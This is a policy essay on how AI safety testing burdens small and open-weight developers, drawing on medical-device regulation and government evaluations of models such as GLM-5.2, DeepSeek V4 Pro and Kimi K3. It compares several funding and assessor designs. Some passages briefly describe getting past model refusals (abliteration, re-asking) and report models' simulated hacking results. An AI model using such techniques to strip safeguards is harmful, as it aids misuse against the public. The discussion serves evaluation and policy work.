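The European Union's Medical Device Regulation was passed in 2017 and took effect in mid-2021. It requires makers to provide stronger clinical evidence and to keep collecting data after launch, and it moved many existing products into higher-risk classes. For all but the lowest-risk devices, makers must get a certificate from a notified body, a private assessor that checks the device and the company's procedures.

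Fewer notified bodies qualified under the new law than under the old one, which created a bottleneck, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026). Devices already on sale also needed new certificates, so a start-up with its first product had to compete for assessors' time with companies recertifying whole catalogues. The median time from application to certificate is now about 19 to 22 months for devices and 17 to 19 months for diagnostic tests. These figures come largely from the industry.

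Some companies withdrew older, low-margin products because recertifying them was not worth the money. Others simplified their products. In interviews for *Navigating Medical Device Certification*, one innovator described deliberately keeping a product in Class I, and a consultant said companies often changed a product to avoid the regulations and ended up with "a less feature rich product". Companies also turned to the United States. In 2010, the companies in Makower's survey had found European regulators faster, more predictable and more reasonable than the FDA. After the new regulation took effect, 89% of companies in a survey by the consultancy BCG said they would prioritize American approval.

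The number of small firms that left the market is unknown. Azamatov and colleagues point out that withdrawn, delayed and abandoned products are not well measured, unlike sales. Sales of digital health products, which mostly face light rules, grow by 15% to 20% a year, compared with 4% to 8% for implants, which face the heaviest. Regulation could explain the difference, but implants are also an older and larger market. There is better evidence that fewer firms can take part in the most heavily regulated segments, because small companies often lack their own clinical and regulatory staff.

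In 2023 the EU extended its deadlines for recertifying older devices to the end of 2027 for the riskiest and the end of 2028 for the rest, provided that the maker applied by May 2024 and signed with a notified body by that September. The EU wanted to prevent shortages, and the extension gave more time to small firms that already had products on sale. It did not help start-ups with new devices, which still had to wait for a certificate before they could sell anything. Measures to relieve an overloaded testing system can therefore unintentionally favour established firms.

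In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform after its own evaluation found the process too complex and costly. The proposal would set legal time limits for assessments and prioritize breakthrough devices and devices for rare conditions. As of October 2026 it still needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, to become law.

Time limits are coming sooner by another route. A separate regulation, already in force as law but applicable from 25 February 2027, allows notified bodies:

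- 30 days to review an application and sign a contract;
- 120 days to audit the company's quality system;
- 90 days to assess the technical documents;
- 20 days to decide and issue the certificate.

The total is 260 days, or about eight and a half months, less than half the present median. Assessors may interrupt each phase a limited number of times, so the real wait could be longer. From 2028 they will also have to publish their median times and costs every year. These will be the first figures on waiting times that don't rely on companies' own reports.

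Neither measure adds assessors. A notified body that can't meet the limits might accept fewer clients, and it could easily turn away a start-up with one unfamiliar product. A law on AI testing could cause the same problem if it created demand for auditors or government testers before there were enough of them, and CAISI already has too few testers to take on many small developers. Legislators could avoid some of this by having each duty start only when assessors can complete the work within a stated time.

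### Are queues and unclear methods worse than fees?

For medical devices, delay clearly costs more than fees. A start-up that spends $500,000 a month and waits 20 months for a European certificate spends $10 million in that time, though some of the money goes on useful work. The highest American application fee is less than a tenth of that $10 million.

Even with shorter queues and clearer methods, the main trial for a complex device would cost about $30 million. The surge of newcomers in Rogers's study followed a cut in the requirements themselves. A government that offered fast, well-explained reviews but still required that trial would remove only part of the barrier.

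In AI, the main barrier for a small developer depends on the test. Computing for a light screening test costs a few thousand dollars, so the main difficulty would be finding out which test counts and getting someone to confirm the result. Clear methods and enough testers would solve most of that problem. A human uplift study, at $1.9 million, is closer to a device trial, and a small developer would need help paying for it even if there were no wait for testers.

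Testing can also benefit the firm that pays for it. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared European and American device rules and found patterns consistent with valuable learning from the stricter American requirements. Testing made buyers less uncertain about quality, although it also delayed entry and made it more expensive. An unknown firm may gain most from reducing that uncertainty, since buyers have little other evidence of its quality. A small AI developer would get the same benefit only if its customers could see and understand the test results.

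### Could regulators accept AI tests in advance?

The FDA can also qualify a development tool, meaning a method for testing or measuring devices. Any firm may then rely on the tool for its approved use without arguing separately that the method is sound, and reviewers don't have to reassess it for each application. Stern's findings suggest that this kind of certainty is valuable, because much of the pioneers' delay came from doubt about what evidence to collect and how to judge it.

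An AI regulator could similarly accept a set of biology tasks for one narrow purpose, such as showing that a model gives no more help than a named older model that specialists have judged safe. The regulator would have to specify how much elicitation the tester must do, which version of the tasks to use and how large a difference in scores matters. A small developer could then run the test, or have a public body run it, and know in advance that the regulator would accept the result.

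Two differences make this harder for AI. First, an accepted test would go out of date quickly. The human body changes very little from year to year, whereas models have outgrown biology benchmarks within months. Each acceptance would need an expiry date, and someone would have to pay for the replacement test. Second, the regulator would need a hidden version of any published test, because developers can train models on the answers.

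The third difference is legal. The FDA's acceptance has value because the agency decides whether a device may go on sale. American law gives CAISI no such power over AI models, so its acceptance of a test would only be advice. It could still matter if a state or large customers treated an accepted test as satisfying part of a developer's safety framework. In the EU, where the law already requires developers above the computing threshold to test, the AI Office could say which tests it considers adequate.

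Perault and McCune worry that a few companies would shape a single official benchmark, and the same risk exists here. The regulator could reduce it by accepting several tests for the same purpose. Developers would then look for the easiest one, so the regulator would have to check that every test caught the same dangerous models.

Under this scheme, public money could pay for the expert work of proving that a test is valid. A firm that paid for that work would help its rivals as much as itself.

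### Who benefits from earlier evidence

The 510(k) route is a closer precedent for relative assessments of AI models than generic drugs are, because a 510(k) device only has to be similar to an earlier one, not the same. The route also shows that a regulator can handle thousands of such comparisons a year.

The safety of this route is still disputed. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded in 2011 that the route was not enough to assure safety. Makower and colleagues cite a study that found that 99.6% of devices cleared or approved from 2004 to 2009 had never had the most serious kind of recall. That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it combines both routes and includes devices that had been on sale for only about a year.

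A weakness of this design is that small differences can add up over many clearances, because a cleared device is legally on the market and the next maker can use it as the comparison. Suppose an AI regulator treats a new model as similar if its score on a test of dangerous tasks is no more than five percentage points above the comparison model's. If the first model scores 20%, five more releases, each compared with the one before, could raise the score to 45% without a full evaluation. If the regulator instead compared every release with the first model, it would require a full evaluation as soon as a score passed 25%.

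Reusing evidence helps later firms, but the first firm has to pay to produce it. In AI this mostly suits small developers, because the richest laboratories usually reach a new level of capability first and can afford the expensive tests. But a small developer that did something new, such as training a specialised biology model unlike any already tested, would have nothing to compare its model to. It would face the full cost and the longest delay, as pioneers did in Stern's study. Public money would do more good funding that developer's tests than funding another routine comparison.

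Followers can also use only the evidence they can see. According to Rogers, the FDA took nearly ten years to move soft contact lenses to a lower class, largely because it relied on data that belonged to the manufacturers. Large AI laboratories likewise own most of the detailed results from tests of their models. A public body that pays for a pioneer's evaluation could require publication of the scores, so that the next developer can compare its own model with them.

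## Do open-weight developers need a different kind of help?

Open-weight developers need test results earlier than other developers do, because they can't take a model back after publishing it. The tests also have to cover what other people could do with the model after removing its safeguards or training it further. Governments can easily test published models, and their reports already help small groups that build on those models. Governments offer much less to a small developer that wants to know before release whether its own model is dangerous.

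### What a developer gives up at release

In the open letter that Microsoft (2026) published, the signatories argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training one from scratch. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists other benefits: users can keep their data on their own machines, and the provider can't change or retire a model they depend on.

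These benefits come with a loss of control. Once people download an open-weight model, its developer permanently loses the ability to watch their copies for misuse, ban users, improve filters or withdraw the model, all of which the developer of a closed model can do. A company that hosts the open-weight model can still monitor its own customers, but anyone can avoid this by running a private copy. Refusal training stays in the downloaded model, but according to UK AISI, people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. One method, called abliteration, edits the parameters to remove the model's tendency to refuse.

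For hacking, attackers may not need to go that far. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software.

Refusals matter more in biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, but still declined some. CAISI described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it relied on prompts and did not test a version with the refusals removed. It also scored the biology answers for detail, not accuracy. CAISI's report therefore gives little idea of how much GLM-5.2 could help someone make a biological weapon if its refusals were removed.

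### How much further training can add

Z.ai's next model shows why testers also need to consider further training. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August 2026, has the same design as GLM-5.2 but went through more extensive post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on huge amounts of text. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had the model practise finding security flaws in controlled environments.

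UK AISI and CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, according to Baptista and Chen. Z.ai may have used different software or allowed more computing, so further training may not explain the whole gap. But CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21% in its own July report, so the two government measurements differed by only about three points, compared with the roughly 30-point gap between the 24% score and Z.ai's figure.

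Few others could match Z.ai's effort, because its stock market value was about $65 billion in July and it knew the model better than anyone. A small criminal group would probably gain much less than Z.ai from training the model further, though a foreign intelligence agency might gain as much.

Testers of an open-weight model should therefore do some training of their own. They could remove the model's refusals, then spend a stated budget, say $100,000 of computing, training it in the dangerous skill with data that an attacker could get. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, that would buy 50,000 processor-hours. The result would apply only to attackers with a similar budget, but it would be much more informative than a score for the model as published. The extra training makes a full test more expensive, which strengthens the case for a public body to do it once.

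### Testing without the developer's consent

Published weights remove several of the usual obstacles to government testing. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. It reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check that it had set the model up correctly. CAISI didn't need an agreement with Z.ai or any of Z.ai's employees' time.

CAISI has tested Chinese open-weight models in this way since 2025. Its first report on DeepSeek, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found that the models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI evaluated it that month, judging it the most capable Chinese model so far but still behind the leading American models.

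CAISI's (2026) report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, shows what such a test can add to a developer's own claims. DeepSeek reported results that matched those of American models about two months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks, including two that DeepSeek could not have trained on, and found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro scored 32% on a set of hacking challenges, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI had committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick those that made the model look weak.

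A university group that modifies V4 Pro can start from this report, but the report covers only general ability, hacking and cost, so the group would need other sources for evidence on biological weapons or safeguards.

Running these models is also cheap. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' list prices, one long attempt at its 32-step simulated network attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the Anthropic models they resembled. Because published weights don't change, another tester can repeat the work later on exactly the same model.

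The government needs somewhere to run the models. In February 2026 NIST asked which companies could host open-weight models for CAISI, as Hansen reported for the trade publication MeriTalk. NIST wanted hosts that could set up a newly released model quickly, confirm it was running correctly and expand capacity at short notice, and that would not keep the test data. It was considering reserving the contract for small businesses and hoped to award it by the end of June. Reserving the contract would help small hosting companies, but small model developers would benefit only if CAISI used the capacity to test models like theirs.

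### A report can't stop a release

The test of Kimi K3 was well timed to give a warning, because UK AISI and CAISI reported their findings four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, while the model was available only as a hosted service. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting a simulated attack, and it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed all 32 in one attempt out of ten. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

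Moonshot published the weights anyway, according to TechInformed. CAISI can't block a release by an American company, let alone one in Beijing. Nobody has shown that Moonshot should have held the model back, since the range had no active defenders and closed models already did better. But if the tests had shown the model to be far more dangerous, the two governments could only have warned people.

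Warnings still have value. UK AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on its hacking tests, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It treats that gap as time for defenders to prepare, and regular testing helps them estimate how much time they have.

For a small developer trying to act responsibly, a test is much less useful after release than before. If the test shows that the model is dangerous, the developer has already released it and can't take it back. Free testing of published models therefore saves later users some money, but the original developer still has to pay for its own tests before release, when they matter most.

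### The American review in August 2026

The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 could have met this need, since it happens before release. But the framework officials previewed for AI companies on 4 August applied only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that posed national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework did not clearly define either condition, and it stated that nothing in it restricted open models after their release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the industry at the time that they were considering adding open-weight models.

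The White House did not explain the exclusion. Tech Brew suggested that a safety review would be "pretty toothless" if anyone could remove the safeguards afterwards. That is a good reason to spend little time reviewing an open model's safeguards, but not to skip a test of its hacking ability, which remains after the safeguards are removed. Politics may have mattered too. The administration wants American open-source AI to become a leading choice around the world, as National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

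Excluding open-weight developers from free testing spares them a review that might delay their releases, but it could also cost them customers. Fortune (2026) reported that some people expected customers to turn to "government-approved" closed models instead. Exclusion can therefore become a barrier to entry, even when the test is free.

Taking part would have been hard for a small group, though. During the 30-day review, developers would have had to limit employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs. A volunteer project with contributors in six countries could hardly do that unless someone else provided the facilities.

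By 13 August the White House was reportedly preparing to include open models in its review once they reached the frontier, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). CBS News reported that the final framework was still unpublished on 10 September, so it is unclear whether it includes open models. Open-source developers largely missed the preview that the big companies got, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Even if the reported plan went ahead, most small developers would remain outside the review because their models are not at the frontier.

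### Testing before the weights are public

A free pre-release testing service for small open-weight developers would not need most of the secrecy in that framework, because the developers intend to publish their weights anyway. The host must still prevent a dangerous model from leaking early. The testers could remove the model's refusals themselves. The one-week test of Kimi K3 suggests that a narrow check need not delay a release for long.

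Such a service would be most useful if developers could also submit unfinished models. An open-weight developer has few ways to make a dangerous model safer once training is over, but before then it can still leave dangerous material out of the training data or drop a planned round of training in hacking. UK AISI believes that methods applied in training, safeguarding, auditing and access could meaningfully reduce the risk, especially in combination, though none guarantees safety.

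Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said this was, as far as he knew, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying weights. Z.ai acknowledged before publishing the weights that it would then lose control over how people changed and used the model. NIST notes that the weights have since been published.

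Z.ai's register of software flaws found with its models listed 2,436 on 18 August, of which only 53 were public, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The rest were under embargo, probably to give software makers time to repair them. A two-week head start is short for repairing more than 2,000 flaws. A longer delay would help defenders more, but would hurt the developer more if a rival published a similar model in the meantime.

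Staged release also requires a hosted service and someone to vet the first users. Unlike Z.ai, which already has both, a university group may have neither. A government could provide them through the kind of hosting contract that NIST was seeking. The host would run the unreleased model for a few weeks and give access to government testers and approved security researchers. The developer would then decide whether to release the weights. The host would have to let testers run all the tests they needed, unlike Kimi K3's hosting arrangements, which limited UK AISI and CAISI to a selection of their cyber tests.

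### One base test for many modifiers

Hundreds of groups may modify the same base model, and most of their changes have nothing to do with severe risks. A group that teaches a model to summarise Portuguese court judgments should not have to test it for biological weapons. If a public body has already tested the base model with its refusals removed and after some further training, the group could rely on that result.

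Suppose that 200 groups modify one base model. Based on the earlier figures, a full evaluation takes 27 person-weeks, or about $210,000 of staff time at $350,000 a year. A light test takes 3 person-weeks and $6,400 of computing, or about $30,000 in total. Suppose also that the extra training doubles the cost of the base test, and that 20 of the 200 groups make changes large or risky enough to need their own light test.

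| Arrangement | Tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation of every modified model | 200 full | $42 million |
| Light test of every modified model | 200 light | $5.9 million |
| One extended base test, with light tests where needed | 1 extended, 20 light | $1.0 million |

Hardly anyone would propose the first arrangement, so the fair comparison is between the other two. The shared base test costs about a sixth as much as 200 light tests and spares 180 groups any testing. Any full evaluations prompted by the light tests would cost extra.

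The savings depend on a clear rule about which changes the base test covers. The rule could cover further training only up to the amount of computing the testers had tried, and exclude any training on hacking or on dangerous biology or chemistry. With a modest computing limit, GLM-5.3 would have failed both conditions. The limit should apply to all training since the base test, including training by other people. Otherwise a series of small modifications could add up to a large one that nobody had tested.

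This rule also suggests how to divide responsibility. The base developer would answer for what people can cheaply do with its weights, including removing the model's refusals, because it can foresee those uses when it decides to publish. A modifier would answer for the abilities it adds, and a company that hosts the modified model would be responsible for monitoring its own customers. California and New York law already places duties on firms that did the expensive training themselves, which is consistent with this division.

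Someone who modifies a model for malicious purposes would not submit it for testing. The base test needs the extra training to account for such people. The light tests are for honest groups that might accidentally make a model more dangerous.

### When an open model fails its test

An open-weight developer could object that free tests don't help it if its model fails. A closed competitor with an equally capable model can add filters, monitor accounts and keep selling. The open developer has no lasting safeguard to add, so a threshold that both models cross could stop only the open one. On this view, a capability test effectively bans open models above a certain level, whoever pays for the test.

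Open-weight developers' complaint about testing seems to come from the risk their models pose rather than the price of the test, so it is separate from the entry-barrier objection. A closed model behind good filters gives attackers less help than the same model with its weights published, and a test that reveals this is working as intended. But that doesn't make the loss to competition any smaller. If a rule stops a small laboratory from publishing its weights, the groups that would have built on them lose too, and legislators should weigh that loss against the harm they expect to prevent.

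The developer can still offer the model only as a hosted service with filters, though this costs money and gives up most of the benefits of openness. It could instead publish a weaker version or retrain the model without the dangerous material. Retraining a model at the EU's threshold would cost about $14 million at the processor price used earlier.

Open-source advocates have a better argument when a similar model is already available. In his commentary for the R Street Institute, Dalton argued that policymakers should ask whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. If anyone can download GLM-5.3, stopping a small American laboratory from publishing a weaker model would protect almost nobody.

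A rule could take this into account by comparing each new open model with the most dangerous one that people can already download. Most small developers would pass, and a relative assessment would usually be enough to show it. Only the leading open-weight developers would face a harder decision, and several of them are large companies.

This rule's weakness is that any reckless release anywhere in the world would lower the standard for everyone else. The best open-weight score on ExploitBench among these models rose from 24% for GLM-5.2 in June to 32% for Kimi K3 in July and 54% for GLM-5.3 in August. By September, a regulator using the rule would have had to accept far more dangerous models than in June, although those models would have added less danger than the first one did.

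## Who should pay for the tests, and who should run them?

Large developers can easily afford to fund frontier testing, including free light tests for small developers, but a public body should choose the testers. Testing a hundred small developers would cost about $5 million a year. Finding enough competent testers is harder than raising that money. Late reviews could also cost a start-up far more than the tests.

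### When developers hire their own assessors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that independent assessors now get most of their money from charitable donors and the AI companies they assess. An assessor that hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to be lenient. Even an unpaid assessor may soften its conclusions to keep access to the developer's next model.

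*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The credits may not have affected METR's findings, but without them METR would have had to find the money elsewhere or do less work.

Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that calls for independent auditors or evaluators to check their safety controls. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Desai (2026), whose firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, correctly points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may do the checking or what independence requires.

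Some standards for evaluators are emerging. In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that represents testing organisations, calls on evaluators to refuse any payment that depends on their findings. California has passed two laws on AI auditing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One sets criteria for verification organisations, and the other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone not on it from auditing compliance with state law.

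Such rules should exclude low-quality assessors, but they could also leave small developers with less choice and higher prices. Brundage and colleagues warn that start-ups unable to manage even a basic audit might give up on launching products.

### Government testing paid for by taxpayers

Under the simplest public design, Congress funds CAISI or another public laboratory, which chooses the models and tests them. A small developer pays only for its own staff's time.

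Khan argues that government could test the leading developers directly. The US government relies on accredited private assessors to check the security of cloud services because officials could not check so many services themselves. That reason hardly applies to AI, which has only about five frontier developers. Government testers could start sooner than a private industry built from scratch, and the developers would not be paying them.

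The argument still holds if a modest number of small developers join. By the earlier estimates, CAISI needs 12 testers for its present work. It would need 25 if it added 100 small developers, and about 75 if it added 500. Seventy-five is a lot for this field, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist non-profits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety testing. METR has between 21 and 50.

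At that scale, a mixed system makes more sense. If private assessors did the 500 light tests, the government would need about 42 testers for the full evaluations. Khan also considers a mixture reasonable if the number of assessments grows.

*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, from the non-profit Federation of American Scientists, proposes a research centre that an outside organisation would run for the Commerce Department. This would get round federal pay limits, so the centre could compete for staff. A prototype would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. A full version might resemble an existing software centre with about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million. Recent centres of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up.

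Taxpayers might reasonably object to subsidising rich firms. CAISI's 20 full evaluations cost about $4.2 million a year in staff time, or $840,000 for each of five large developers. The public gets useful information for that money, but a firm with $10 billion in revenue could pay its share with less than 0.01% of that revenue. The objection is a good reason to charge large firms, but it doesn't justify denying small firms a free test.

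Free testing could also invite frivolous requests. For this reason, Lewis, Reichman and So wanted drug companies to pay part of the cost of public trials. For AI, a refundable deposit of a few hundred dollars and a limit of one free test a year would probably deter most idle requests without excluding serious small developers. The limit would also protect the test, because a developer that could submit 50 versions of a model might release whichever scored safest by luck.

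### User fees with waivers for small firms

A government tester could instead charge developers for reviews and waive the fee for small firms. Full evaluations for the five large developers and the programme for 100 small ones would together cost about $9.4 million a year. Splitting that equally among all 105 developers would cost each about $90,000, which could stop a university project. If the five large firms paid for everything, each would owe about $1.9 million, or less than 0.02% of revenue for a firm with $10 billion in sales.

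If an agency ran the frontier AI tests itself, a fee waiver would cover their whole cost, so it would be worth more than a waiver in drug or device regulation.

If one of the five firms stopped developing frontier models, the agency would lose a fifth of its income until it raised the others' fees. The firms could also use their position as funders to press Congress for quicker or more lenient reviews. A firm that outgrew the waiver would suddenly owe $1.9 million, so fees should rise gradually with a firm's size. An annual fee would be better than a fee per model, because charging per model would give developers a reason to submit fewer models.

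### A common industry fund

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a fund that would select and pay assessors, instead of leaving this to the developers. Leading AI companies might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, close to what large listed companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund and rotate assessors so that none worked with the same company for too long.

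Contributions from five companies would total $50 million to $250 million a year. Testing 100 small developers would take 2% to 10% of that. If small developers had to contribute at the same rate, one that spent $10 million would owe $5,000. A charge based on spending would therefore burden newcomers much less than a fixed fee.

Capital spending is a poor measure of a developer's size, though, because a developer that rents its processors may have little capital spending. Contributions should also be based on spending on rented computing. If joining the fund is voluntary, a company can refuse to pay and still use any tests the fund publishes. A compulsory levy would prevent this.

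Anthropic also suggests pooled funding, through government or an industry fund, so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. Brundage and colleagues discuss levies too, and payment by insurers, who want accurate risk estimates because they pay for the losses. They recommend no single model, because there is little evidence about which works best. That caution is sensible, but paying assessors through a fund at least removes the most obvious conflict of interest.

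### Testing vouchers

A government could also give each small developer a voucher to spend with an approved assessor. A hundred vouchers of $30,000 for light tests, and ten of $210,000 for models that needed a full evaluation, would cost about $5.1 million, close to the cost of having CAISI do the same work. Developers would avoid the government's queue and could pick an assessor who understood open-weight models.

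Developers could also pick the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic warns of this "evaluator shopping" even when developers pay for the tests themselves, and vouchers would make it cheaper for them.

Vouchers also don't immediately relieve the shortage of assessors. If demand pushed the price of a light test up to $45,000, a small developer would have to pay the other $15,000 itself. Some assessors might not want the work at any likely price. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors choose projects partly by how risky the system is and how much they expect to learn. A routine check of a modified older model involves little risk and teaches them little.

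Governments should therefore build up the supply of assessors first. The think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to use grants and competitions for this, and to consider expanding government testing. OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation would let CAISI give grants to new assessors. Khan warns that whoever awards the grants will influence which testing methods spread.

### A clearinghouse that assigns assessors

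The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers, so auditors would no longer need a developer's goodwill to get their next job. Companies that opted in would fund the system through fees.

Suppose one of ten accredited auditors is lenient. If developers choose their own auditors, they could all hire that one. If the clearinghouse assigns auditors at random, each developer has a one in ten chance of getting the lenient one, and a one in a hundred chance of getting it two years in a row. Anthropic proposes a similar safeguard, in which government agencies would rate evaluators and could assign highly rated ones at random, especially when the stakes are high.

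Random assignment works only if enough auditors are qualified for each kind of test. A specialist in computer security can't judge a biology test, so each auditor has to be drawn from those with the right expertise. If only two qualify and one is lenient, that one will get half the work.

A company that expects a bad result may also decline to join. Joining would have to be compulsory or bring some benefit, such as access to government contracts. Small developers would need their fees waived or paid from the large firms' contributions.

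The Federation prefers government oversight of private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have constrained the independence of federal agencies. CAISI's frequent changes of director show why that independence matters. But a federal clearinghouse could come under political pressure too. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

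| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | What a small developer pays | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Taxpayers | The agency | Staff time, perhaps a deposit | Too few testers; political pressure |
| User fees with waivers | Mainly large developers | The agency | Nothing while the waiver lasts | Dependence on a few payers |
| Common industry fund | Large developers | The fund | Nothing, or a small share of spending | Companies refuse to join, or shape the tests |
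| Vouchers | Taxpayers | The developer | Any cost above the voucher | Lenient or scarce assessors |
| Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | Nothing if others cover its fee | Developers stay out; too few specialists |

These designs can be combined. A compulsory levy on large developers' spending could pay for government testing of the most capable models, and a clearinghouse could assign private assessors to the light tests. Small developers would pay little, and no developer would choose its own examiner.

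### What happens when a review is late

Under the blueprint OpenAI published on 2 June 2026, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI review before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would test their abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. In a later statement, *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI again called for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems.

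Under one option in Anthropic's framework, an agency could stop a developer from releasing more models until it had completed the required evaluations. Another option would require the agency to go to court first.

Suppose the law gives CAISI 30 days and the review takes 90. A start-up spends $3 million a month and has $36 million in the bank. A large firm has annual revenue of $10 billion and loses $100 million in sales for each month it waits.

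| Rule after CAISI misses the deadline | Total wait | Start-up's spending while it waits | Large firm's lost sales | Review finished before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release allowed | 1 month | $3 million (8% of its cash) | $100 million (1% of revenue) | No |
| One 30-day extension, then release | 2 months | $6 million (17%) | $200 million (2%) | No |
| Hold until the review is finished | 3 months | $9 million (25%) | $300 million (3%) | Yes |

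The large firm loses more money, but it still has older models to sell. The start-up uses a quarter of its cash, although some of that spending would go on useful work. Holding the model back costs the start-up $6 million more than OpenAI's rule would, which is nearly 30 times the price of a full evaluation. A free test with a long queue could therefore be a worse barrier to entry than a full-price test done promptly.

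OpenAI's rule is much easier on the start-up's finances, but the start-up would have no government result to show customers when it released its model. A large firm can rely on its reputation and its own published tests. A start-up hoping to sell to federal agencies might have to wait anyway, because of the blueprint's condition on government purchasing.

The harm to public safety would be greater, because OpenAI's rule would restrain developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. Khan suggests either giving CAISI enough money to keep up or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. An extension would work well for a review that was a week or two late. In the example, it would delay both firms by another month and still let them release their models before the review was finished.

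Small firms would probably face late reviews more often, because CAISI has good reason to test the most capable models first. Small firms would wait longest if models were held back until they were reviewed, and under OpenAI's rule their models would be the most likely to be released without review. Limiting how many models each firm could have under review at once would ease both problems.

Congress could make the rule depend on an early light test, which takes one to two weeks. If the model appeared no more dangerous than one that specialists had already judged safe, its developer could release it even if the rest of the review was late. Otherwise, the developer would have to wait for the review, up to a fixed limit. Most small developers would then avoid a long delay. The limit should be longer for open-weight models because nobody can recall them after release.

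### Who writes the shared tests

Large laboratories could shape the tests under any of the five designs, because they employ many of the people who know how to build them. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI work with frontier developers on ways to measure how much AI is speeding up AI development, and would rely on measurements the developers supplied. Khan argues that this influence could outlast the law: "A neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime."

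Such influence could hurt small developers even if the test were free. For example, a standard might require months of account-monitoring records, which a company with a popular chatbot has but a group that publishes open weights does not. Or it might require so many repeated runs that only a large firm could prepare for it.

The common fund is especially exposed to this problem. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large developers, provide the initial funding. The fund would also approve testing methods. They would limit the members' influence by giving the work to an independent non-profit and consulting academics and civil society groups. Small developers should also have a formal say, since the methods would apply to them.

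Khan accepts that industry has to contribute expertise, but wants a public body to make the final decisions, publish its methods and have independent experts check them. If the tests were compulsory, the agency would also have to invite public comment before changing them, so a small developer could object to a requirement before it took effect. Most small developers had no such chance with the White House's voluntary testing framework, which officials previewed for large companies.

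### What a pass would mean

Customers might treat a pass from a public tester as a guarantee that a model is safe. Desai warns that they could make this mistake with any favourable report that leaves out major risks, and a government's name on the report would probably make the mistake more common. Researchers still find it very hard to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

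A public tester should therefore avoid the word "pass". It could report that a particular version of a model did no better on hacking tests than a named older model, and add how hard the testers tried and which risks they did not test. Brundage and colleagues recommend stating the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdrawing the finding when those assumptions no longer hold. They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a quick check from a deep investigation. A small developer could still show customers such a report, which would be more informative than a badge.

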